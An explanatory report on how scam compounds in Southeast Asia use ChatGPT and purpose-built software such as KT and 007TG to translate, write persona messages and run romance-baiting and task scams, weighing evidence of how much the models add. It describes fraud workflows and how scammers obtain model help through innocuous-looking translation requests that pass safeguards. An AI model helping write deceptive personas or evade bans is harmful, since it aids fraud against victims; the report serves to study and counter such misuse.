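# Evidence on the Use of Language Models in Cryptocurrency and Investment Fraud

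## How investment fraud works and how AI use in it can be known

Investment fraud means taking money for an investment that does not exist, often through a fake trading website or app. In one common form, romance baiting, the fraudster first builds a friendship or romance with the target over weeks or months, almost entirely by text message. Since at least 2023, criminal groups have used language models, the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to translate, draft messages and invent the people targets believe they are talking to. This use is well established, but it is harder to say how much the models add, which depends partly on the stage of the fraud in which they are used.

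An older name for romance baiting is "pig butchering", a loose translation of a Chinese term that likens the victim to a hog fattened for slaughter. FinCEN (2023), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, used that name in the heading of its main alert on the fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) avoid the phrase because they consider it dehumanising, and FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026) uses the term "relationship investment scams".

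### From a wrong number to a blocked withdrawal

In November 2023 a woman in Lake County, Ohio, answered a text from a number she did not know, and she and the sender began talking about hobbies and religion. On his instructions she opened an account at Crypto.com, a legitimate cryptocurrency exchange, and moved money into it. When she wanted to withdraw funds, he told her she would have to pay more first. She paid until she had nothing left, and he then threatened to send people to "take care of" her friends and family. By the time she reported it to the FBI in June 2024, she had lost about $663,352, her life savings. This account, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio as *Ohio Woman Loses Life Savings in Cryptocurrency Investment Scam* (2025), comes from federal prosecutors' claim to seized cryptocurrency and remains an allegation.

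Her case follows the usual course, from an approach through a period of trust-building to the extraction of money. A misdirected text takes little effort, since the operator can send it to many people and continue only with those who reply. According to the same office's *Ohio Brother and Sister Lose More Than $1M in Cryptocurrency Investment Scam* (2025), another Ohio victim answered a text meant for someone named "Zach" and was soon chatting on Telegram with a supposed investor who called herself "Shaw Goddess". Other operators pose as an old friend getting back in touch. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (Acharya and Holz, 2024), which drew on 2,570 confirmed victim accounts from public abuse reports among other material, describes social media and dating apps as typical starting points.

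The target and the new friend then chat daily for weeks or months. The friend gradually brings up money, describing how well they or someone they know has done from cryptocurrency, and then offers to help the target invest. The friend shows the target, step by step, how to move money from a bank to a real exchange, and from there to an "investment platform" that the operator controls.

No trading takes place on the platform, and the operator decides what figures appear there. A man interviewed by the Baltimore television station WMAR had sent a little over $35,000, and within a month the platform showed a gain of about $150,000. Early on, the operator often lets the target withdraw a small sum, which costs little and is more convincing than a chart. FinCEN tells banks to watch for the resulting pattern, in which a customer receives about as much cryptocurrency as they earlier sent out, or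 slightly more, and then sends much larger amounts.

Victims never receive the large withdrawal they request. When the man in the WMAR story tried to cash out, he was told he owed more than $30,000 in taxes. This was almost as much as he had put in, but a victim who believes a $150,000 balance is real has a reason to pay the tax. Fees, account freezes and invented system errors serve the same purpose. The "Zach" victim grew suspicious because the site locked his funds and then told his sister to pay a 10 percent tax upfront, and he knew roughly how taxes work. In the Lake County woman's case, prosecutors mention only "additional payments"; they describe the small early withdrawals and the fake tax as features of the wider scheme.

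OpenAI calls the stages ping, zing and sting in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), while Gressel and colleagues call them hook, line and sinker. The middle stages correspond only loosely. OpenAI's "zing" covers any strong emotion, including greed or alarm, and can occur in the same message as the first contact. In romance baiting, the middle stage is a relationship that takes time to build.

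Cryptocurrency suits the extraction of money because the victim carries out most of the transfer. The victim buys real coins on a legitimate exchange and sends them to an address the operator controls, and no bank can then reverse the payment. FinCEN describes a 2022 case in which the operators immediately moved over $10 million from five victims through numerous private wallets and swapping services to hide its source. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes brokers who help launder such funds before the money re-enters the banking system.

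Criminals who use this method risk having the money traced, because many cryptocurrencies' transactions and addresses are all recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger. Investigators used a blockchain to trace about $200,000 of the "Zach" victim's money to a single address, and Tether Limited, the company that issues the token held there, froze the balance.

### Who does the work

Much of this fraud comes from scam compounds, guarded sites where large numbers of workers carry out online fraud. About three quarters of the known compounds are in the Mekong region of Southeast Asia, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR). It cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries, but says detailed data on the workforce are hard to get. Survivors told the office about walled sites with armed guards, some of them over 500 acres, with supermarkets, restaurants and casinos inside.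 Other operations run from an apartment or a hotel.

Most of the workers are there because they were deceived about the job or its conditions. *Forced online scams* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's migration agency has seen victims from more than 80 countries. Typically, a recruit answers an advertisement for work abroad, and the recruiters' associates then lock them up, take their identity documents and force them to work through violence and debt. AP's *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers* (2026) adds that many of those trafficked are educated English speakers, which suggests that operators lacked people with good English before software could write it for them. Raids have freed thousands of people, but observers cited in OHCHR's account say the centres soon reopen or move, with new recruits.

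Gressel and colleagues reconstructed the staffing of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar from insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and figures confirmed by the division's personnel staff. They found that 87 percent of the staff worked on approaching targets and building trust. The remaining 13 percent, about 40 people, handled extracting the targets' money, management, money laundering and the technical systems. The researchers later apply the 87 percent figure to scam labour in general, although it comes from only this division.

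The lowest-level work is routine. One Malaysian survivor described registering social media accounts with bought identities and collecting "key information" from each new contact: age, job, city, family, hobbies and investment experience. The team used this information to decide whether to continue. Workers drop people who have little money, rarely answer or stay suspicious. They chat with the rest in character, following scripts and working under quotas. Another survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, which was chosen because most men would not ask about the details. Once the target trusts the persona, the worker hands the conversation to a senior specialist.

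Conversation takes up so much of the labour because every target needs separate attention, day after day, and many will never pay. Taking the money is quicker and involves only the targets who get that far. One survivor had heard from a team leader that a copy of the fake platform, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. A language model that writes and translates messages is therefore relevant to the work that most of the workforce does. The alternative to using one is labour from people whom the operator holds by force and may hardly pay.

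### What uplift means

Uplift is how much more an operation achieves with AI than it would have achieved without it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses the term for the extra harm that an actor causes with AI, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. Anthropic discusses these measures in relation to computer intrusions, but they apply fairly well to fraud. Speed would be how quickly a group can answer a target or start work in a new language, and scale would be how many targets it can keep in conversation. Depth is the least obvious measure to apply, but its nearest equivalent is probably how far the operator draws each person in and how much that person loses.

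Each measure needs to be compared with what the same group would have done without a language model. Operators already had scripts, translation software and coerced staff. Americans reported $2.57 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud for 2022, though ChatGPT was available for only about a month of that year.

A sound test of uplift would compare operators who use a language model with similar operators who use older tools, working on similar targets over the same period. It would count the people who paid and how much they lost, and include the targets who dropped out along the way. Message counts are a poor substitute, since a group can send ten times as many messages without finding more people willing to pay. The operators need to be similar because groups that adopt AI may be richer or better run, in which case they would have taken more money anyway.

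OpenAI reports that in political influence campaigns, some AI-written social media posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. It attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. It also thinks that the means of reaching people, such as mass texting or targeted advertising, matters a good deal in scams, however much AI the operation uses. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it grants that its evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons between scams. Still, the posts show how easily one could credit a model with views that came from an account's existing audience.

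### Five kinds of evidence

Outsiders learn about AI use in investment fraud from provider reports, workers' testimony, examinations of software, payment data and experiments, because criminal groups do not publish trials of their methods.

A provider is a company that runs a language model and sells or gives access to it. Its investigators can read what a scam operator typed, often including instructions for a persona or requests to translate a victim's reply. But they see only their own company's users, so they cannot follow a group that moves to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. They also seldom see what happened to the victim. OpenAI's information about how much money the scams took comes largely from what the scammers typed, which OpenAI says it cannot verify, and workers with quotas have good reason to exaggerate. Providers' reports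 also cannot be used to estimate how common a practice is. Anthropic, for example, says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. Providers may miss some fraud entirely. Anthropic found that in one network of dating apps, the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

Scam workers can describe what they did at work, whichever company's model they used. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions or specialist jobs. To protect the interviewees, the researchers worked from field notes instead of recordings. They added detailed questions about AI only in late 2024, so their findings on it rest on 34 interviews. Two researchers independently classified a shared part of the notes and largely agreed, which supports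 the classification but not the accuracy of the interviewees' memories. The participants came through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and all were physically safe by then, so the sample excludes people still held by scam operations. Workers who pass a target to a manager before the money is taken may also never learn how much the target lost.

Investigators sometimes obtain the software itself. They can tell from the code whether a program sends messages to a model through an API (a connection that lets software use a model without a chat window) and whether a person has to approve each reply. They can also find signs of intent, such as developer documents for the dating apps that described a component that became active only while an app store was reviewing the apps. But a feature in the code may never have been used, and a program that could talk to thousands of people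 may have had few customers. Investigators need records from the people who ran the program to learn how often it worked.

Payment data are the most direct evidence of harm. A blockchain shows amounts, dates and addresses, but not who or what wrote the messages that led to a payment, so an analyst needs separate evidence that the owner of an address used AI. It is also hard to match the sums to victims. In the case that included the Lake County woman, the FBI had identified 33 victims with losses of about $4.9 million and five more affected accounts with losses of about $1.07 million, yet the seized tokens were worth over $8.2 million. Prosecutors believe the surplus also came from crime but cannot say whose money it was. Mixed funds are likely to be common, since Southeast Asian groups now share financial infrastructure across several illegal trades, as Koroleva reported in *UN Report Details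 Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026). Payments made by bank transfer may not appear on a blockchain.

Researchers can arrange the comparison themselves only in an experiment. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, a person and a language model, both following the same general plan for winning trust. That control makes the experiment less like real fraud. University recruits with six hours of training stood in for workers in scam compounds. Because the researchers could not steal from anyone, each partner ended by asking the volunteer to install a harmless app, a much smaller request than asking for their savings.

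## ChatGPT in Southeast Asian scam compounds

Most of what outsiders know about language models in scam compounds comes from workers who left and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI has banned several networks of accounts that it believes operated from Cambodia and Myanmar. One of the first public signs of this use came from a man who was targeted in 2023. He met someone on Tandem, a language exchange app, and the two moved to WhatsApp. The contact, who claimed to be from New York, thanked him for his kind words and added, "As a language model of 'me' I don't have feelings or emotions". He grew suspicious and contacted Sophos, a security company whose reports on fake trading apps he had read.

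Sophos' *Sha zhu pan scam uses AI chat tool* notes that this message was fluent while the text around it was grammatically awkward, and concludes that the scammer had probably copied it from a chatbot. The odd phrase "of 'me'" looks like the work of someone who tried to adapt the chatbot's stock disclaimer but did not understand it well enough to delete it. Sophos could not tell whether the tool was ChatGPT, Google's Bard or something similar, and it did not trace the sender to a particular compound. It thought a chatbot could help a worker write like a New Yorker and make it easier to chat with several people at once. Sophos was guessing from a screenshot, but people who did the work have since given much the same reasons for using chatbots.

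### Duncan Okindo's four months in KK Park

In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, says many of the forced labourers he worked with in KK Park, a heavily guarded compound in Myanmar, used the free version of ChatGPT. He spent four months there, working in a large room with hundreds of others, all at desktop computers. He had flown to Bangkok in December 2024 for what he thought was a customer service job, but says he was abducted at the airport and taken across the border. *I Lost Hope The African Jobseekers Tricked into Cyberslavery* (Kelliher, Mureithi and Savage, 2025) reports that he had sold his cattle and borrowed money to pay a recruitment agency 200,000 Kenyan shillings (£1,150).

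He targeted US estate agents, whom he found on property websites such as Zillow. Estate agents publish their contact details and have a good reason to answer a rich stranger. He wrote to dozens each week, posing as a wealthy investor who had made a lot of money from cryptocurrency. Sometimes he claimed to be a cattle rancher from Texas and sometimes a soybean producer from Alabama.

The bosses supplied a day-by-day script for a week-long fraud, including when to discuss properties and when to bring up cryptocurrency. Romance baiting takes much longer. Okindo used ChatGPT for what the script didn't cover. It gave him local expressions an American would use, and when a real estate agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in some US community, he copied the question into ChatGPT and used its answer to reply. "If you miss any point, the realtor will know that you are a scam," he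 told Reuters.

The agent then lost the money much as romance-baiting victims do, through a new cryptocurrency account and a fake trading platform. Okindo said he also used ChatGPT to improvise new approaches, and that some of these drew in people who had already lost money to fraud.

The bosses wanted at least two agents a day to make a deposit and at least ten conversations going at all times. If the deposit quota applied to each worker, each would have needed 14 paying victims in a seven-day week from the dozens of agents approached, a remarkable success rate for cold selling. The quota is therefore better evidence of the bosses' demands than of actual deposits, and Reuters gives no figure for how many of Okindo's targets paid. Okindo said the bosses beat workers who fell short and shocked them with electric batons. Wilson, a former scam worker interviewed in NPR's *Cambodia cracked down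 on scams costing Americans billions* (2026), also described electric shocks for missing quotas.

Okindo got out in April 2025, after Thailand cut off electricity to KK Park and other compounds and forced his captors to release some of the workers. Fortune (2025) reports that Myanmar's military entered KK Park that October and announced it was shutting the compound down.

Reuters could not verify all the details of his account. A representative of HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group that helped rescue him, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds that year, and the outline of his story matched what about a dozen other forced labourers had told Reuters. This is good evidence that he was there and did the kind of work he described, but the only evidence for his use of ChatGPT, and for how well it worked, is his own word. OpenAI declined to comment on his account beyond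 a general statement that its model refuses requests that break its anti-fraud rules and that its investigators cut off violators.

Two Burmese men told Reuters that they used ChatGPT in other compounds. One of them was already working as a forced scammer when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and said that it transformed his job. He specialised in romance, and could woo dozens of targets at once with the chatbot's poems and flirtatious messages. He said the writing also made victims "trust more in us". His testimony is unusually useful because he had done the same job without the tool. However, Reuters does not report how many targets he could handle before, or whether more of them paid afterwards. Three men are also a small sample compared with the 145 compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed.

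### Golf comments and fake review jobs

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), published that February while Okindo was still in KK Park, describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to operate from Cambodia. The users' main language seems to have been Chinese, and they wanted text mostly in Japanese and Chinese, with some in English.

The scammers first approached people publicly on Facebook, X and Instagram, using accounts with pictures of young women, at least some of them copied from real models or influencers. They used ChatGPT to write comments, which these accounts posted under other people's posts, some of them months or even years old. The targets were typically men whose profiles suggested they were over 40, often in the medical professions. The comments were often about golf, and many ended with a question.

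When a man responded, the exchange probably moved to direct messages and then, often within a few days, to a more private messaging app. The "woman" might say that she distrusted social media or was about to travel somewhere without access to it. Her messages became more affectionate, and she made excuses if he asked for photos. Later she boasted of a large profit from foreign exchange, cryptocurrency or gold, which she often credited to a relative in finance. The fraud then followed the usual steps, including the invented fee on withdrawals.

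The workers mostly used ChatGPT as an interpreter, to translate targets' messages into Chinese and their own replies from Chinese. At other times they asked it to reply in a particular tone, such as a flirty young woman's, and gave it a biography with the persona's education, job and hobbies. The biographies typically mentioned that she dabbled in online investment, so that a worker could bring it up later without seeming out of character.

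OpenAI gives no count of accounts, targets or victims. The conversations mentioned individual transactions worth thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not see whether any took place, but it thinks at least some targets lost money. It also found that many attempts failed. Some targets called the exchange a scam or told the worker to leave them alone, and some public comments drew no response.

This case has some outside support. OpenAI passed what it knew to Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's *Cracking Down on Organized Crime Behind Scam Centers* (2024) then reported that the company had disrupted activity that appeared to come from a newly established compound in Cambodia and targeted Japanese and Chinese speakers. OpenAI's summary of the case cites Meta for the link to a compound. Meta's investigation started from OpenAI's lead, so the two accounts are not fully independent,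 but Meta could examine activity on its own platforms that OpenAI could not see. Meta published no losses for this operation either, and its figure of over two million accounts removed in 2024 covers scam centres in five countries.

In the same month, OpenAI reported a second group that appeared to be in Cambodia. It ran a task scam, which offers pay for trivial online tasks and then demands deposits before victims can withdraw their supposed earnings. According to OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), the group mainly used ChatGPT to translate short messages between Urdu and English. A "recruiter" advertised remote work at, for example, $300 a day plus bonuses, and a "mentor" then taught the target to post five-star reviews on websites that imitated luxury brands. The target filed 25 to 35 reviews a day on a training account and watched the earnings rise quickly. To withdraw them, the target had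 to pay an "activation fee", if necessary with money borrowed from friends or family.

These translated conversations also show signs of a poor success rate. Many targets were highly sceptical, and mentors had to ask people why they had stopped answering. OpenAI thought that few targets probably paid, though conversations and online reports suggested that some did. Mentors still had to talk at length with people who paid nothing, and a cheap translator makes that kind of work less expensive.

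### Six languages for one task scam

The network that OpenAI named "Wrong Number" was also a task scam that probably operated from Cambodia. It worked in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. Its users usually translated a target's message into Chinese, then translated a Chinese reply into the target's language. Some of the employers they claimed to represent, including a supposed scooter rental company, already had a public reputation as task scams.

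OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (June 2025) follows one approach from the beginning because the network happened to text an OpenAI investigator in the UK. ChatGPT had written the message, a group text to eight numbers. The network directed anyone who replied to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. One Telegram message told a potential victim to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and transfer it to an unnamed merchant. The network offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, over 500 times the rate of some sellers, who charge less than $10 for a thousand.

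The early messages on WhatsApp and Telegram did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. They were routine, so the operators could send every recruit the same template. The model was useful once a recruit wrote something that needed its own answer. The operators may have used another company's model to write the template.

OpenAI could not measure how many people the network reached. It saw "employees" demanding refunds, which indicates that some had paid, and real users defending the companies on social media. According to public reporting, some of the companies charged new recruits a joining fee and used part of the money to pay existing recruits just enough to keep them interested, which may explain why some users defended them.

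### Fake experts and a room full of investors

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) covers networks banned over the previous three months, most of them probably in Cambodia or Myanmar. One Cambodian operation asked ChatGPT for detailed biographies of invented investment experts and employees of fictitious trading firms, and then for social media messages in those characters' voices. Its workers also often pasted in what appeared to be a target's message and asked the model to continue the conversation as the persona. In those exchanges the model wrote the reply, which is a larger role than translating one a worker had already written.

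Another Cambodian operation sent bulk text messages to US numbers, and again one reached an OpenAI investigator. The message invited the recipient to a WhatsApp group named like a legitimate investment firm. In the group, about half a dozen accounts were discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had written all the parts and translated the conversation from Chinese as a single block. Eventually the expert would suggest that the newcomer invest too.

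A staged group chat can save scammers more labour than help with a private chat, because they can translate the conversation once and show it to many newcomers. But the method does not depend on a language model, since the scammers already had the conversation in Chinese. After WhatsApp banned the groups, they used ChatGPT to write messages blaming the bans on false reports by a competitor.

A scam centre that was very probably in Myanmar used ChatGPT for office work as well as fraud. Staff used it to draw up schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some also asked about the penalties for running online scams. OpenAI doesn't give the number of targets or total losses for any of the October networks, so its report covers their methods in much more detail than their results.

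### The Poipet network

The network that OpenAI reported in July 2026 combined several kinds of fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) tentatively places it in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that earlier public reporting had linked to scam compounds. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Some workers used dating personas to win targets' trust, then proposed investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as gambling companies offering bonuses, or as police demanding fines for serious crimes.

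As in the earlier cases, this network used the model to write and translate messages. It also used the model to make images, including forged passports, legal notices, confirmations of stock purchases and a cryptocurrency trading screen. In the golf case, the workers had copied photographs of real women and made excuses when targets asked for more. An image generator lets a worker produce a document to suit a particular story without knowing how to edit images. The trading screen probably added less, because it was only a picture and working copies of fake platforms already appear to have been cheap.

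Users also turned to ChatGPT for help recruiting and managing workers. They made social media adverts for "chatters" to work in Poipet, offering travel, board, lodging and immigration papers. They kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and translated discussions of visa overstays and recruitment bonuses. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI says it cannot determine any individual's circumstances, but compounds are known to use such debts and fines to hold people. In June 2026, Amnesty International said it had interviewed 73 people released from Cambodian compounds and concluded that all were trafficking victims, NPR reported.

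OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that the operation may have dealt with hundreds of targets across all its frauds. Users mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses and does not know the total. If Okindo's account is right, one worker could approach dozens of people a week, so a few workers would reach hundreds within a month. OpenAI's estimate may be lower than this pace suggests partly because far fewer people reply than receive a first message. OpenAI may also have seen only some of the network's conversations.

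### What cheap translation adds

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that most of the scam activity it had disrupted added AI to existing methods, and that scammers mostly used ChatGPT for relatively simple tasks such as translation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) found the same tendency across the other operations OpenAI had banned, including hackers and political influence campaigns. The details of the scam cases support this. The golf fraud went from flirtation to a fee on withdrawals, a sequence that would have been familiar before ChatGPT existed, and Okindo's bosses had written his timetable.

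OpenAI has a commercial interest in finding that its product adds little to crime, and its reports would not include a group that had built its fraud around some other model. Which requests ChatGPT will fulfill also affects the count. It may refuse to plan a fraud, but a request to translate a friendly message looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or from someone with a foreign boyfriend. OpenAI places translation in a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. Scammers may use ChatGPT mostly for translation partly because it does not refuse those requests.

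Even if the finding is right, a task that is simple for the model can matter a great deal to the fraud. A Chinese-speaking worker in Cambodia cannot hold a conversation in Kinyarwanda without help. Before language models, the operator could have looked for workers who spoke the language or used ordinary translation software, and the availability of that software makes the model's uplift smaller than it first appears. But a language model can also follow instructions about tone and character, explain a local housing market and keep to a persona's biography. Okindo used all of these abilities in a fraud aimed at professionals who could easily have noticed his mistakes about property.

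The evidence that ChatGPT helped scam workers reach more people is better than the evidence that it made targets trust them more or lose more money. The Burmese worker's dozens of simultaneous romances and the six languages used in "Wrong Number" both suggest that the same staff could deal with more people, or with people they could not otherwise have reached. This saves work in the most labour-intensive part of the business. A few former workers had the impression that ChatGPT increased targets' trust or losses, but OpenAI recorded targets who were sceptical, silent or angry. These failures do not show that ChatGPT was useless, because workers without it also fail often, and none of the cases includes a comparison group that did not use it.

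The saving also depends on how much labour costs the operator. A boss who uses forced labour has less reason to replace workers than an ordinary employer. Fortune describes workers sending messages in shifts of 12 to 16 hours. ChatGPT may appeal to such a boss mainly because it widens the choice of workers, since someone trafficked from Kenya or Myanmar can use it to pass as a Texan. It can also help managers give orders to workers who do not speak their language, as the Poipet network's translations between staff suggest.

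Copying text by hand limits these gains. Okindo copied questions into a chat window, and most of the exchanges OpenAI describes fit the same routine. In the Date Bait operation, by contrast, a model held conversations with targets. A worker who has to move every message between two windows can manage only so many conversations, however quickly the model writes. To get past that limit, an operator needs software that connects the model directly to the messaging app.

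## Software with built-in AI sold to scam operators

Scam operators can buy software with a language model built in. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that researches conflict and security, worked with the Associated Press to examine two products that workers had used in scam compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines. One is KT Smart Translation, and the other is 007TG, a suite of about a dozen programs for running large numbers of social media accounts. With either product, a worker can use a language model without opening ChatGPT or copying text between windows.

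Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, used such software for about a month. According to AP's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each target fall in love with her. He told AP that he usually chatted with over 100 people in a shift, switching between dozens of profiles, while supervisors carrying electric batons walked between the desks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026) identifies the software as KT and the compound as Tai Chang. It adds that he was beaten for poor results and later paid 500,000 rupees (about $5,300) for his release.

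Records Koorimannil smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries that month, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a port officer in Argentina and a pastry chef in Turkey. That is almost 1,700 people a day, or about two a minute over a 14-hour shift, so most can have received little more than a first message, though AP calls them victims. His estimate of 100 chats a shift better indicates how many conversations he was holding.

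### How the investigators looked inside

The investigators learned which products to examine from interviews with scammers. They then downloaded KT and CloudSeven, the 007TG program for monitoring staff (Di Girolamo, 2026, *Deceptive by Design*). Both are desktop applications built with Electron, a common framework that packs the user-interface code into a single archive file. The investigators unpacked those files to find which AI services the programs could call, but they could not see the code that ran on the sellers' servers.

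The investigators had less access to SCRM Champion, the 007TG program that handles conversations, because its code was encrypted. Its public help pages listed the outside services it used. The investigators also found a 2024 advertisement on a freelancing site, apparently posted by someone connected to 007TG, that listed what an engineer would have to build. The advertisement shows what the seller wanted, but some of those features may never have worked. The investigators researched the companies behind the products using business registers, domain records and archived web pages.

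They installed a trial version and asked two of KT's chatbots which model they ran on. Both answered GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This is weaker evidence than code, since a chatbot can be wrong about its own model and a developer can tell it what to answer.

AP's other material included tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photos from scam centres and interviews with three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries. This evidence makes it fairly certain that compounds used software of this type. It is less clear how common these two products were, because Di Girolamo doesn't say how many customers either had.

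### One message through KT

A worker signs in to the persona's social media accounts inside KT, which supports 14 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and the messaging app Zalo. If the pastry chef writes to Ella in Turkish, KT can translate his message using Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT or Papago, a South Korean translator. Together, the four services cover over 100 languages. The worker reads the translation and types an answer in a language they know. KT translates the answer into Turkish, and the chef receives it from Ella's account.

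If the chef asks about an unfamiliar subject, the worker can open a chatbot without leaving the program. Users can give KT's roleplay bot information about a particular profession. The bot retains this information and suggests replies that suit the worker's role. Another bot searches the web, a third gives access to Google's Gemini, and a fourth is for reporting faults in the software. Duncan Okindo got similar help in KK Park by copying estate agents' questions into ChatGPT.

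All four bots appear to reply in Chinese by default, even when the user writes in another language. A worker who cannot read Chinese would have to translate a suggested reply before judging whether to send it, so the roleplay bot is probably most useful to Chinese speakers, while the translation is useful to almost anyone. KT's own menus come in over a dozen languages, including Burmese, Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic, Oromo and Mizo, a language of north-east India. Because menus are for the person operating the software, this selection would suit a trafficked workforce better than the sales offices of most Chinese exporters.

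KT also records the conversation. A supervisor can have it translated into Chinese at any time, and so can check on a worker without sharing a language with the worker or the target.

Di Girolamo says large language models power all four translation services, although Google Translate, DeepL and Papago were available before ChatGPT. The chatbots more clearly depend on language models, but there is no evidence of how often workers used them, or whether Koorimannil did.

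### Automatic replies and the rest of the 007TG suite

Unlike KT, SCRM Champion can answer messages by itself. Its AI assistant, which the seller announced in January 2025, creates automatic replies and suggests follow-up messages. SCRM Champion brings 15 platforms, including WhatsApp, Telegram, LINE and Instagram, onto one screen. SCRM probably stands for "social customer relationship management", software that businesses use to keep track of customers on social media.

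The assistant connects to OpenAI's models through an API. It also uses Dify, a platform for building applications with language models. Dify lets a developer switch between models, pass one model's output to another, and filter text before it reaches any model. The encryption prevented the investigators from determining which OpenAI models the program used or whether it also used other companies' models.

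In principle, a target could write to a persona and get an answer that no worker had read. It is unclear how much of a fraud ran this way, because "automatic reply" could mean a greeting to new contacts or a conversation lasting weeks, and many legitimate shops use automatic replies. The 2024 advertisement suggests that the seller did not fully trust the software even to translate. The seller asked for a way to translate a message back into the original language, presumably as a check, and for an option to send text to a human "customer service" before it went to the recipient.

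The advertisement also asked for a system to manage leads, or possible customers, that would show users whether a colleague had already spoken to the same person and let them share contacts. SCRM Champion later advertised automatic transfers and follow-ups. These features would help avoid an awkward second introduction both in a sales office and in a compound, where junior workers hand promising targets to a specialist.

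Managers could also use the software to monitor workers. SCRM Champion could produce performance reports and track changes in the emotional tone of a target's replies, which Di Girolamo thinks could show overseers how well a worker was doing. CloudSeven recorded working hours, took random screenshots of workers' desktops and generated reports on their behaviour.

CloudSeven's code named more than 20 models and providers, including OpenAI, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Users could choose specific versions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 3 Opus. But a name in the code shows only that the program could call that model. A separate file handled the monitoring, and the investigators could not tell which models it used, if any.

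Other programs in the suite helped operators reach people. EchoData screened phone numbers across platforms, particularly WhatsApp and Telegram, and Tiger SMS sold virtual numbers for registering new accounts. Promo Picasso sent messages in bulk and gave each account a separate IP address to make bans less likely. None of these jobs requires a language model. If a group contacted far more people after buying the suite, the phone numbers and disguised accounts might explain most of the increase.

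### Who sold the products

Both sellers presented their software as a tool for Chinese businesses that wanted customers abroad, and sold it mostly on Telegram. 007TG was founded in 2017 and had at least 13 Telegram channels. Di Girolamo concludes from shared domain registrations and nearly identical web pages that 007TG was probably the same business as HiSeven, a marketing and technology company registered in Singapore. HiSeven signed a memorandum of understanding with Alibaba Cloud in 2024, and Alibaba Cloud's online marketplace listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven.

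Much less is known about KT's owners. KT's advertising names a Singaporean company that does not appear in Singapore's business register. KT has at least six nearly identical websites. The users quoted in their testimonials are probably invented, since their photographs come from LinkedIn profiles with other names. Customers can pay through Tron, a cryptocurrency network that Asian criminal groups often use.

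The evidence that the sellers knew who their customers were is indirect. It consists mostly of KT's concealed ownership, the payment methods, and features for hiding identities and avoiding bans. Aggressive but legal marketers might want some of those features too, and AP says that the software has both legitimate and illegitimate uses. *Deceptive by Design* states in a headline finding that the companies' marketing targeted criminals, but the summary on C4ADS's website says that it "likely" did, which fits the evidence better. C4ADS also notes that naming a company does not imply that it broke the law.

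In December 2025, near the end of the investigation, 007TG said it was closing because hackers had compromised its servers and it could not restore them. HiSeven began taking down its websites the same month. Di Girolamo considers the real reason uncertain and notes that trade on Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace popular with the scam industry, effectively stopped at about the same time. Some evidence does support 007TG's explanation. Chinese authorities had seized the website of another product, Haiwang SCRM, and published logs from it. According to those logs, the people behind Haiwang had access to SCRM Champion's administration page and had probably tried to knock the platform offline.

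### What OpenAI and Google answered

AP found that ChatGPT and Gemini had the most prominent roles in the two products. OpenAI and Google replied that they have robust programmes for stopping scammers. OpenAI also used AP's information to identify and ban three accounts that had supported online scams. AP found no evidence that the American companies whose technology the scammers used had broken the law.

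The effect of the bans is hard to judge. If one of the accounts belonged to a software seller, closing it may have cut off many workers at once, at least until the seller opened another. If all three belonged to individual scammers, the software would have kept working for everyone else.

### A demonstration in Las Vegas and a bot on Telegram

In August 2026 Eric Huber, who leads work on disrupting criminals at TD Bank, demonstrated several other products like KT and 007TG at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Witts (2026), in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*, reports that specialised criminal groups sell these products ready-made to scam gangs and adapt them to the buyer.

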